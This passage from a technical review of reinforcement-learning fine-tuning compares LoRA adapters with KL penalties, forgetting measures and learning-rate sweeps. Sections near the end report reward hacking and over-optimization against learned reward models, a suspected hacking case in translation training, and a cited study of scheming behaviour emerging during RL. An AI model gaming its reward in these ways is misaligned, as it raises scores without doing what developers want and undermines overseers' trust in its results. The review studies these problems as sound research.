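| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.202 |

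With $k_3$ in the reward, the supposed penalty pushes this policy further away.

Shah and colleagues tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in the reward and in the loss by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics. Training collapsed partly or completely at all four coefficients with $k_3$ in the reward, and several runs became unstable with $k_1$ in the loss. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss, and $k_1$ in the reward scored higher. At $\beta = 0.05$, its relative advantage over $k_3$ in the loss averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on unrelated science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. In both stable set-ups, smaller coefficients gave better scores.

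A study that compares an adapter with "the KL penalty" in GRPO is therefore usually comparing it with something close to a forward-KL penalty, which has a different optimal policy from a reverse-KL penalty. In the earlier two-token example, the reference model gave the rewarded token a probability of 10%. The optimal policy gives it 23% at $\beta = 1$ and 94% at $\beta = 0.2$ under a reverse-KL penalty, compared with 32% and 82% under a forward-KL penalty, using the formula from Tang and Munos. Neither penalty is stricter at every coefficient, so a result against one does not carry over to the other.

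### Which measure predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared the best score each method achieved on older benchmarks at each level of new-task performance. Supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting at the same new-task score.

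To find out why, they needed far more runs than was practical with language models, so they built a small digit classifier. Its task was to name any digit with the same parity as the one pictured, so for a picture of a 4, "2" and "8" were both correct. Many output distributions could therefore be equally accurate, as with a language model's answers. They first trained the network on digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Each training method produced about 500 models, including checkpoints from partway through training.

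They then fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting for each candidate measure. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| Measure | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by the old task's Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
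| Change in internal activations (L2) | 0.55 |
| Weight change, L1 (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |
| Rank of the weight change | not applicable |

Forward KL was the best predictor, but its advantage over reverse KL was small compared with the advantage both had over the weight measures. On the language models, the fit for forward KL had an $R^2$ of 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noise in estimating KL and accuracy.

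They also trained the classifier on supervised labels from the fully accurate distribution closest in KL to the original model, and it forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. When the supervised labels came from the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning, the classifier forgot as much as that network had. The final distribution therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm that produced it, at least in a network this small.

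Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting. They trained two small language models on three tasks, with GRPO and two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, and estimated forward KL from 100 evaluation examples. Across the 18 results, the correlation was 0.52. This corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.27 for a linear fit, which isn't directly comparable with an $R^2$ from a quadratic fit.

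Much of the looseness in the relationship between KL and forgetting comes from pooling tasks whose KL values differ widely in scale. A Llama model trained with GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle had a KL of 70.6 and showed no forgetting, while a Qwen model fine-tuned on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points on other tasks. Within each task, the same published values give correlations of 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both general knowledge and the arithmetic puzzle, although each correlation is based on only six results.

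Those correlations mostly reflect the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. GRPO had the lowest KL and the least forgetting for every model and task. Between the two supervised methods, the one with the higher KL caused less forgetting in four of the six cases. Comparing an adapter against a KL penalty within reinforcement learning is likely to resemble this harder case, where the methods are similar and KL ranks them poorly.

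*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relationship between KL and forgetting in models of seven and eight billion parameters trained on documents. KL on the training data correlated positively with forgetting for synthetic news (0.22 to 0.54), but three of the four correlations for biomedical text were negative. Each correlation used only six runs, so values between −0.81 and 0.81 are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute the finding of Shenfeld and colleagues.

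In Shah and colleagues' runs, Qwen2.5-7B had a lower forward KL with $k_3$ in the loss than with $k_1$ in the reward, on both mathematics and biology questions, yet it scored worse on both subjects. The policy with the lower KL is therefore not always the better one, although these scores combine new learning with retained ability and so are not a clean test of forgetting.

This evidence suggests that KL on the new task can be used to identify a run that has moved much further than the others. When runs have similar KL, comparing them requires direct tests of the abilities in question.

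### Why weight changes and rank are poor substitutes

The predictor table gives little support to the argument, sometimes made by developers, that an adapter must have preserved the model because the weights barely moved. Shenfeld and colleagues saw both large weight changes without forgetting and forgetting after small ones. Even the Fisher-weighted measure, which accounts for the update's direction, reached an $R^2$ of only 0.58, perhaps because its formula is accurate only for small changes.

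Multiplying an attention layer's value matrix by ten and dividing the output matrix that follows it by ten leaves the policy unchanged, ignoring any bias terms. The KL is therefore zero, even though the weight changes are very large and normally of full rank. By contrast, a rank-one update to the output layer moved the earlier two-token policy by 1.96 nats.

The table lists rank as "not applicable" because every method that Shenfeld and colleagues tried produced full-rank updates, so they could not test rank as a predictor. Testing it would require a matched comparison of adapters at several ranks.

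Even the number of changed weights can be misleading. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the apparent sparsity of reinforcement-learning updates to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds very small changes away. In 32-bit precision, the sparsity disappeared and the models' performance did not change.

### What to log

A run that is meant to show whether an adapter can replace a KL penalty should record four things at regular checkpoints:

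- **KL on the training prompts.** This is the drift that a penalty would limit. Record reverse KL with both $k_1$ and $k_3$, and forward KL on stored responses from the reference model. Give each per token and per response, along with the average response length.
- **KL on unrelated prompts.** Use one fixed set for all runs, covering abilities that the training data leaves out, and report each kind of prompt separately. Forward KL is the natural choice because the reference responses can stay the same.
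- **Reward on held-out prompts.** Checkpoints make it possible to compare runs at equal reward instead of equal training time. If the reward comes from a learned model, add a measure that played no part in training, to catch over-optimization.
- **Scores on held-out abilities.** These show directly whether the policy can still do what it did before.

The scores are necessary even when KL is low, because an average over tokens can hide a change in one decisive token. Suppose the reference model opens its response to a request with a refusal 90% of the time, and training reduces that to 10%. The forward KL at that token is 1.76 nats. If nothing else in a 500-token response changes, the average is only 0.0035 nats per token, even though the policy now rarely opens with a refusal.

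## Training an adapter by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

Several teams have trained adapters by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, with good results. To attribute these results to the adapter, a study must compare an adapter with full fine-tuning, each trained with and without the penalty.

### The two-by-two test

Let $S$ be a run's score on a measure that played no part in training. The two-by-two test compares the effect of dropping the penalty under the two methods:

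$$I = \big[S_{\text{adapter, none}} - S_{\text{adapter, penalty}}\big] - \big[S_{\text{full, none}} - S_{\text{full, penalty}}\big].$$

If an adapter can replace the penalty, the first bracket should be close to zero and the second clearly negative. Suppose the adapter scores 70 with or without the penalty, while full fine-tuning falls from 70 to 50 without it. Then $I = 20$. If all four runs score 70, the adapter scores are the same as before, but $I = 0$ and the task didn't need a penalty.

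Each of the four cells needs its own learning rate, because full fine-tuning may need a lower rate without a penalty than with one.

The test also needs several random seeds. Kazakov and Javat fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B without a penalty with three seeds and got accuracies of 77.3%, 77.7% and 64.5%. If every cell varied that much independently, a single run per cell would give $I$ a standard deviation of about 15 points, and reducing that to 3 would take 25 runs per cell. Using the same seeds in every cell should help, since the third seed was also the worst for nearly all the other methods they repeated.

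An experimenter can also compare scores at equal drift. The KL that the unpenalized adapter reached could be the target for full fine-tuning, with a controller adjusting $\beta$ to meet it. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, the first team to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models used such a controller. At each update, it raised $\beta$ by up to 2% if KL was above the target and lowered it by up to 2% if below.

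### PPO with a rank-8 adapter

The idea that an adapter makes the KL penalty unnecessary comes from Sun, Gupta and Iyyer's *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*. They started from the public supervised LLaMA 7B checkpoint and reward model of AlpacaFarm, an open-source platform for preference training, and ran PPO on 20,000 instructions. They applied a rank-8 adapter with $\alpha = 64$ to the attention matrices only, and used $\beta = 0.02$ in the runs with a penalty.

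To evaluate a model, they had a pool of language models compare its answers to 805 instructions with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The adapter results are averages of three runs at 100 steps:

| Training | Penalty | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint, before PPO | – | 37.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, released by AlpacaFarm | Log-ratio, negative values set to 0 | 46.7 |
| Adapter | Log-ratio, negative values set to 0 | 47.5 |
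| Adapter | Log-ratio ($k_1$) | 46.7 |
| Adapter | Half squared log-ratio ($k_2$) | 47.1 |
| Adapter | $k_3$ | 49.0 |
| Adapter | Jensen-Shannon divergence | 49.8 |
| Adapter | None | 48.2 |

Dropping the clamped penalty raised the win rate by 0.7 points, or about six of the 805 instructions. This is good evidence that the penalty was unnecessary for this score, but not that training without any penalty is best, since the highest win rate came with a penalty based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the policy and the reference model from their mixture. The $k_3$ result is harder to interpret because Sun and colleagues subtracted $k_3$ from the reward, which can push a policy away from the reference model. KL did grow faster with $k_3$ than with the $k_1$ penalty.

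The adapter alone did not keep drift low. By step 180, the unpenalized policy's KL was about six times that of the policy trained with the $k_1$ penalty. Across all configurations, win rates were highest when KL was between about 0.05 and 0.12 nats per token (10 to 24 nats for a 200-token response) and fell beyond that range. The unpenalized runs still scored 47–49%, and most configurations had stopped improving by about step 100, so early stopping may have partly substituted for the penalty.

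The results also show a sign of over-optimization. In one configuration, Sun and colleagues rewarded KL instead of penalizing it, to see what happens far from the reference model. The reward model's score rose in proportion to the square root of KL until KL reached about 0.16 nats per token, then levelled off or fell. Win rates had started to fall at about 0.12, so the learned reward seems to have kept rising over a range of KL where the judged quality of the answers declined. Both thresholds are rough readings from scattered points, but they are evidence against the idea that rank 8 prevents over-optimization.

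Sun and colleagues didn't run full fine-tuning without a penalty, because they had two A100 GPUs and it would have needed eight. They acknowledge that this run is critical for testing their hypothesis. The released AlpacaFarm model can't take the place of that run, because its developers used a penalty and trained it for the equivalent of only 40 of Sun and colleagues' steps.

They also hypothesize that LoRA restrains the policy mainly because it freezes most of the weights, including the feed-forward (MLP) layers, rather than because of its low rank. Many developers now put adapters on those layers as well, so the effect, even if confirmed, might not occur with their adapters. The win rate was about six points lower with a scaling factor of $\alpha = 1$ than with $\alpha = 64$, so an adapter with a small $\alpha$ might have looked better restrained only because it had learned less.

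Sun and colleagues also report that adapters reduced the damage PPO does to factual accuracy. They asked each model for short biographies and used FActScore, which splits a text into individual facts and checks what share of them are true:

| Model | True facts (%) | Facts per response | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 39.7 | 19.3 | 121 |
| Full fine-tuning with penalty | 34.5 | 37.1 | 248 |
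| Adapter with penalty | 39.4 | 26.7 | 171 |
| Adapter without penalty | 38.4 | 33.9 | 218 |

The adapter trained with a KL penalty beat the fully fine-tuned model by 4.9 points, but its biographies were 31% shorter, and a short biography can include only the best-known facts. Multiplying the first two columns gives about 10.5 true facts per response for that adapter and 12.8 for the fully fine-tuned model. The unpenalized adapter's biographies were closer in length to the fully fine-tuned model's, and it still led by 3.9 points, so length may not explain the whole gap. But the fully fine-tuned model was also trained for a different number of steps, and nobody has separated the effect of that difference from the effect of the adapter.

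### A two-by-two test on a small model

In 2026, Rottman and colleagues compared adapters with full fine-tuning, each with and without a KL penalty, but on only one model. Their larger experiment used only adapters, and trained Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on GSM8K, at six ranks from 4 to 128, with and without a penalty of $\beta = 0.05$. They used a single seed, 300 steps per run, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and adapters on all linear layers. They put the $k_3$ estimate of the KL divergence in the loss, so the penalty acted more like a forward-KL penalty.

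Removing the penalty made little difference to accuracy. These are the changes, averaged over the six ranks:

| Model | GSM8K (points) | MATH-500 (points) | GPQA (points) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.04 | −0.10 | +2.19 | −6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | +1.49 | −0.07 | −0.68 | −5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.20 | −0.17 | +0.84 | −11% |

The comparison is noisiest on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Without the KL penalty, Gemma scored nine points lower at rank 32 and nearly six points higher at rank 4.

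The penalty probably had little effect on these runs. Most of the KL values that Rottman and colleagues plot for Gemma's adapters are below 0.1 nats, and at 0.1 nats a coefficient of 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the loss. The penalty's gradient is also small near the reference model. Runs that stay this close to the reference should give similar results with or without a penalty, whether they stay close because of low rank, a low learning rate or short training.

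KL rose with rank in all three models and was about ten times as high at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below. Rottman and colleagues take this as support for their theorem, which gives a loose upper bound on KL that increases with rank. However, the higher-rank and lower-rank policies had not reached the same reward. Without the penalty, Gemma's GSM8K accuracy rose at every increase in rank, from 48.2% at rank 4 to 52.3% at rank 128, so some of the extra KL may have come with extra learning.

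The trend is even harder to interpret because the value of $\alpha$ is missing. If $\alpha$ was a fixed multiple of the rank, as is common, the first update would be 5.7 times as large at rank 128 as at rank 4, with roughly 32 times the KL. Step size alone would then produce a strong rank trend. If $\alpha$ was the same at every rank, early learning should hardly depend on rank, and the trend would be more interesting.

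For the two-by-two test, Rottman and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B with a rank-16 adapter and with full fine-tuning. The reward combined correctness with points for format, and they averaged it over the last 50 steps:

| Method | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-16 adapter | Just below 4.0 | Just below 4.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 3.0 | 0 |

This is the pattern the hypothesis predicts, with $I$ at about 3. Each adapter run also had about a tenth of the KL of the corresponding full fine-tuning run, while the penalty lowered KL only modestly under either method.

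The weak point is the full fine-tuning result. Even with the penalty, full fine-tuning scored 3.0, against almost 4.0 for the adapter. Thinking Machines found that the two methods reach the same peak reward when each has a suitable learning rate, so the gap suggests that the rate for full fine-tuning was unsuitable. Rottman and colleagues say they kept hyperparameters fixed, and they report no separate rate for full fine-tuning. If they used $5 \times 10^{-6}$ throughout, that was five times the rate in Hugging Face's full fine-tuning run on a 3-billion-parameter model and half the rate in its adapter run.

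Step size could also explain the gap in KL. By the first-step calculation, with $\alpha = 32$ and a layer with 1,024 inputs, full fine-tuning's first update would be about seven times as large as a rank-16 adapter's. If both updates moved in equally sensitive directions, full fine-tuning's would cause nearly 50 times the KL.

Rottman and colleagues call their results preliminary and list the single seed and fixed hyperparameters among the limitations. A rank-16 adapter worked with a training recipe that failed for full fine-tuning, but this doesn't establish that full fine-tuning needs a KL penalty.

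Dropping the KL penalty saves less time than the paper states. The text gives a saving of 7–20%, but the runtimes in the tables work out to 5–11%. The tables list average savings of 6.8, 18.3 and 20.1 minutes, so the text may have reported minutes as percentages. The timings are also noisy. At rank 128, training Qwen took 104 minutes without the penalty and 87 with it, even though leaving out the penalty means less computation.

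Dropping the KL penalty need not save much memory either. Sun and colleagues hoped that developers could avoid keeping a reference model in memory, but an adapter already makes a second copy unnecessary. If training started from the frozen weights, switching off the adapter restores the reference model. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) computed their penalty this way in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*.

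### Full fine-tuning without a penalty

Other studies show that full fine-tuning can train well without a KL penalty. Thinking Machines compared full fine-tuning with adapters down to rank 1 on mathematics problems, using an objective with no KL term and a separate learning-rate sweep for each. The fully fine-tuned models didn't fall behind the adapters, which suggests that the penalty isn't essential to full fine-tuning on these problems.

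The same sweeps suggest a weaker version of Rottman and colleagues' claim. Adapters performed well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did. An adapter may therefore tolerate a badly chosen rate better, which is useful to a developer who can't afford a sweep. This tolerance would also explain how the same recipe could leave an adapter unharmed but destroy a fully fine-tuned model.

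Kazakov and Javat's results limit even this milder claim. They trained without a penalty, apparently with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for every method, and full fine-tuning worked while adapters of rank 128 and 256 collapsed. A rank-64 adapter reached 73.1% with a batch size of 64 but only 8.7% with a batch size of 128, and a second seed gave almost the same results. Larger batches meant fewer updates in their set-up, but a rank-8 adapter trained with equally few updates still reached 64.0%.

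With a constant learning rate and a batch size of 64, every method tested collapsed immediately, including adapters. A short learning-rate warm-up followed by a gradual decay fixed this without any penalty. An unpenalized run can therefore collapse because of its learning-rate schedule, which can be fixed without adding a penalty or lowering the rank.

No study here has all four cells with tuned learning rates. The scores in this table are on different scales, so only values in the same row are comparable:

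| Study | Adapter, penalty | Adapter, no penalty | Full, penalty | Full, no penalty | Learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 47.5% | 48.2% | 46.7% (released model) | Missing | Not matched |
| Rottman and colleagues | Just below 4.0 | Just below 4.0 | 3.0 | 0 | None reported separately |
| Thinking Machines | Missing | Same peak as full | Missing | Same peak as adapter | Tuned separately |
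| Kazakov and Javat | Missing | 79.3% (rank 1), 4.7% (rank 128) | Missing | 77.3% | Apparently shared |

### Why reasoning recipes drop the penalty

Developers of reasoning models often leave out the KL penalty for reasons unrelated to adapters. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open replication of DeepSeek's reasoning training from February 2025, which used PPO with simple rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. The next month, *DAPO* (2025) described a large-scale recipe, also without the penalty, that raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, from near zero to 50%. DeepSeek's method had reached 47% with the same base model.

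*DAPO* argues briefly that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started, so a limit on that movement is unnecessary. How much the limit would reduce the reward depends on whether the recipe sums the penalty over the response or averages it over tokens. If drift is 0.05 nats per token, a 10,000-token answer has a KL of 500 nats. With $\beta = 0.04$, a summed penalty would subtract 20 from the reward, when a correct answer adds only 1. An averaged penalty, as in GRPO, would subtract 0.002.

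The *DAPO* recipe is evidence that training can work without a KL penalty, but not that dropping the penalty helped. In a step-by-step comparison that starts from a GRPO baseline at 30%, *DAPO* attributes the improvement to other changes, such as a higher upper clipping limit and the removal of prompts that the policy always or never solves.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a smaller recipe that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 27 hours on eight GPUs. It used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that corrects a bias towards long incorrect answers. The example command in the paper's code repository, sail-sg's *understand-r1-zero*, sets the KL coefficient $\beta$ to 0 and the learning rate to $10^{-6}$. *DAPO* used the same learning rate, which is a fifth of the rate Rottman and colleagues report.

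Two studies measured the effect of the penalty, and both found a trade-off. *APO* (2025) reports that a vision-language model trained without the penalty scored higher on a visual mathematics test at most training steps, but consistently worse on general benchmarks. Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a command-line terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Its developers chose $\beta = 0$, which removes the penalty. Lambert adds that GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models are also trained without one.

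In agents that use tools over many turns, the policy being updated also drifts from the copy that generates its data, which is slightly older or numerically different. In TMax, instability increased in conversations with more than ten assistant turns and was absent in those with fewer than five. Developers now tend to limit this drift instead of the policy's distance from the reference model.

A KL penalty can also help prevent collapse during training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch with GRPO and penalized divergence from the policy that had generated the current data. When the reward came only at the end of a response and was rarely positive, removing this penalty made the error rate rise during training. The experiment had no pretrained reference model, so it provides little evidence about forgetting, but it shows that some runs collapse without any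 KL term.

Reinforcement learning may itself keep many unpenalized runs stable. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that, even without adapters, training a given pretrained model with checkable rewards changes much the same regions of the weights across datasets and algorithms, and largely avoids the directions that each matrix amplifies most. Full fine-tuning often stays stable on mathematics too, so an unpenalized adapter's stability there may not come from its low rank.

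### What a learned reward changes

A reward model can become less reliable as the policy drifts, but a checker for mathematics applies the same rule throughout. *DAPO* uses a checker to avoid reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing what the developers want. Lambert says the KL penalty now plays a smaller role partly because rewards from checkers carry a lower risk of over-optimization.

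Suppose the reference model gives a certain bad response once in a million times, and the reward model scores it one point higher than every other response. By the formula for the optimal policy, a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$ results in a policy that gives the bad response 2.2% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, the figure is 99.8%, and without a penalty it is 100%. The penalty therefore keeps the bad response rare only if the coefficient is large enough relative to the reward error. An adapter has no mechanism for balancing the size of that error against how unlikely the response was under the reference model. In practice, training might never sample such a rare response, but that is equally true of full fine-tuning.

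A checker that made no mistakes would give the bad response zero, and no KL coefficient would be needed. Real checkers can make mistakes, and developers often add hand-written rewards to them. Kazakov and Javat awarded up to 0.75 points for well-formed output, less than the one point for a correct answer, so that the policy would not favour format over correctness.

The KL penalty is an imperfect defence against a flawed reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recounts experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which continued optimization against one reward model eventually lowered the score from a more reliable one. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty can reduce reward hacking significantly, but it also restricts what the policy can learn. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that hacking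 still occurs with the penalty. It proposes adversarial training, in which the policy learns to score highly while the reward model learns to give the policy low scores. To replace the penalty, an adapter would have to prevent about as much hacking as the penalty does.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how reward hacking changes with an adapter's rank during training against a learned reward model. Developers who use adapters with reward models generally pick one rank. For example, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used rank 256 for both the policy and the reward model, on the expectation that adapters of that size would behave like full fine-tuning.

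The closest test of the penalty comes from machine translation. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained NLLB-200, a translation model, with GRPO and a rank-16 adapter. The reward came from two learned scorers, one that compares the meaning of the source and the translation and one that predicts human quality ratings. On Basque and Traditional Chinese, varying the penalty weight $\beta$ from 0 to 0.05 barely changed translation quality. This extends the result of Sun and colleagues to another task with a learned reward but, like their study, lacks a comparison with full fine-tuning.

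Garcia-Estrada and colleagues also report a possible case of reward hacking. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on Yoruba raised the overlap with human translations by only 0.12 points, while the score from a separate quality model fell by 0.006. They suspect that the policy had learned to raise its reward scores without translating better. Before training, they had found that the scorer that predicts human ratings ranked Yoruba translations less accurately than the other scorer. Such a small drop is weak evidence of reward hacking, but it occurred with a rank-16 adapter in place.

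*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) provides the closest evidence on the effect of rank. In that paper, an unwanted behaviour learned during reinforcement learning emerged about equally at ranks 8, 16 and 32.

A direct test would train adapters of several ranks and a fully fine-tuned model against the same reward model, with and without a KL penalty, and have human judges or a stronger reward model score every checkpoint. If low rank filters out exploits, a plot of these scores against the training reward model's scores should show low-rank policies doing better at the same training score. If all the policies follow one curve, low rank only slows their movement along it, and stopping full fine-tuning earlier would have the same effect.

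Until such a test exists, keeping the penalty is the cautious choice with a learned reward, and some safety researchers use both an adapter and a penalty. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) trained rank-32 adapters on only two of the attention matrices, but set the KL coefficient to 1.0, 25 times the value in *DeepSeekMath*, and added a separate KL term for benign prompts.

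## Testing whether adapters preserve capabilities

The best-known evidence that adapters limit how much a model changes comes from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward and usually no KL penalty. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that adapters learn less than full fine-tuning but also forget less. Later studies that measured both learning and forgetting across a range of learning rates suggest that much of the difference comes from step size.

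### The original evidence

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using both continued pretraining and instruction fine-tuning. For continued pretraining they used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. For instruction fine-tuning they used 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers or 103 million tokens of mathematics problems, repeated up to 16 times. The adapters had ranks of 16, 64 and 256, covered all the attention and MLP matrices, and used $\alpha = 2r$.

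They measured learning on HumanEval (164 programming problems) and GSM8K. To measure forgetting, they averaged the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). All three are multiple-choice tests of common sense or general knowledge, so they can't detect damage to translation or long-form writing, for example.

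| Training data | Best new-task score, full (%) | Best new-task score, rank 256 (%) | Old-task score, full (%) | Old-task score, adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, instructions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

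The old-task scores don't always come from the same checkpoints as the best new-task scores, but the pattern is still clear. After training on code, the adapters kept seven to ten points more of their old-task accuracy than full fine-tuning did, but a rank-256 adapter kept less than one point more after training on mathematics.

Biderman and colleagues point out that a model that changes less will forget less, so they also asked which method causes less forgetting for the same amount of learning. The answer depended on the data. On code instructions, a rank-256 adapter reached about the same HumanEval score as full fine-tuning with less forgetting. On mathematics instructions, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off. In continued pretraining on mathematics, the two methods were about equal until full fine-tuning scored higher on GSM8K with no more forgetting.

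They also trained on Tülu-v2-mix, a broad collection of conversations and other tasks that resembles alignment data more closely. Adapters matched full fine-tuning on chat quality, mathematics and general knowledge, even at the lower ranks, and caused less forgetting after six passes through the data.

### Weight decay, output variety and high-rank updates

Biderman and colleagues compared adapters with two standard regularizers on models trained on the code instructions. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, and attention dropout randomly ignores some of the connections between tokens during training. Models trained with either regularizer learned and forgot about as much as models trained with ordinary full fine-tuning. The model trained with a rank-256 adapter learned as much and forgot less.

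Weight decay and dropout are weak baselines for preserving abilities, because ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero rather than their pretrained values, and dropout makes no use of the pretrained model. Biderman and colleagues didn't test a KL penalty, and only cite earlier suggestions that LoRA might replace it.

"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" measured variety by sampling 50 answers to each HumanEval problem and counting how many were different. Full fine-tuning produced the fewest distinct answers, the base model produced the most, and LoRA was in between. This was true of both correct and incorrect answers. The paper describes the measure as crude, because two programs can differ only in formatting.

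Another of their tests suggests that the extra variety had limited practical value. They estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts solves a problem. Full fine-tuning did better than the rank-256 adapter for $k$ below 64, and the two were equal beyond that. If the adapter's additional answers had included many different ways to solve the problems, the adapter should have overtaken full fine-tuning given enough attempts.

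Biderman and colleagues also measured how many directions full fine-tuning uses. For the code pretraining runs, they subtracted the original weights from the trained ones and counted the singular directions needed to account for 90% of the variance in the difference. Even at the earliest checkpoint, the count was 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it grew with more data.

This doesn't prove that learning to code requires a high rank. Adding a little random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar spectrum, so many of those directions may contribute nothing to the task. Biderman and colleagues accept that a low-rank solution might exist even though full fine-tuning doesn't usually find it. They analysed only continued pretraining, which uses far more data than most alignment training.

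### How to read a Pareto plot

A Pareto plot can show whether a method is better or has only changed the model less. It plots each checkpoint's score on the new task against its score on old tasks. One checkpoint *dominates* another if it scores at least as well on both axes and better on one. A method's *Pareto frontier* is the set of its checkpoints that none of its other checkpoints dominate.

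Suppose each method uses the learning rate that gives its best new-task score. Full fine-tuning scores 64 on the new task and 56 on old tasks, while an adapter scores 63 and 58, so the adapter seems to learn less and forget less. Now suppose full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate scores 63.5 and 59. This beats the adapter on both, so a developer who wanted to protect old abilities would have done better to lower the learning rate than to switch to an adapter.

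If every full fine-tuning run that reached 63 on the new task scored below 58 on old tasks, the adapter would have an advantage at that level of learning. A Pareto plot shows this matched comparison at every level of learning instead of just one.

The plot's reliability depends on which runs it includes. Biderman and colleagues varied the length of training but used one learning rate per method, chosen for how well the model learned the new task. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) varied the learning rate for full fine-tuning, but for LoRA it fixed the learning rate and varied rank, $\alpha$ and the choice of matrices. Changing $\alpha$ partly makes up for a fixed learning rate, but the plot may still miss LoRA's best checkpoints. A method with more runs also has more chances to produce a good result by luck.

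*Learning-Forgetting Optimality in Supervised Finetuning* found two shapes for the frontier between learning and forgetting across models and methods. In some cases, forgetting increases gradually with learning. In others, the model learns without forgetting until a change of recipe pushes it over a cliff, causing severe forgetting with no additional learning. Near a cliff, an adapter could look far safer than full fine-tuning only because its learning rate happened to fall on the safe side.

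### Sweeping the learning rate

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* made these plots by sweeping the learning rate for each method. Its smaller experiment used a GPT-2 model with about 123 million parameters, pretrained from scratch on 8 billion tokens of web text. This experiment measured forgetting by the rise in the model's loss on that text and learning by the fall in its loss on the new data. The larger experiment trained Llama-2-7B for one pass over the mathematics instructions that Biderman and colleagues used.

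For every LoRA checkpoint in the GPT-2 experiment, some full fine-tuning checkpoint learned at least as much and forgot less. Full fine-tuning also had the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting on Llama-2-7B. When the comparison used only the learning rate at which each method learned most, LoRA learned less and forgot less, as in the original result, so the two results are compatible. Full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower learning rate.

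The sweeps seem fair to LoRA. On Llama-2-7B, full fine-tuning used four learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$, and each of the three LoRA ranks used four from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-4}$. LoRA's best learning rate is usually about ten times that of full fine-tuning, but its lowest rate here was only five times higher, so its lowest-rate runs took relatively smaller steps. LoRA also had 12 runs to full fine-tuning's four, so the number of runs does not explain why full fine-tuning did better.

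In Biderman and colleagues' experiments, a lower rank reduced forgetting but also reduced learning. Higher ranks generally had better trade-offs between the two, which is the opposite of what we would expect if low rank itself protected old abilities. Rank can therefore control how much a model learns and forgets without improving the trade-off.

However, the result has an important gap because the settings in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* list LoRA runs only for mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off. Their strongest evidence for LoRA came from code, but *Optimizer-Model Consistency* ran its code experiments only with full fine-tuning. A full learning-rate sweep on code instructions would test that evidence directly.

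Small differences on the Llama plot also mean little. The paper treats a gain of 0.1 percentage points as significant when it selects frontier points, but the standard error of a 64% score on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, is about 1.3 points.

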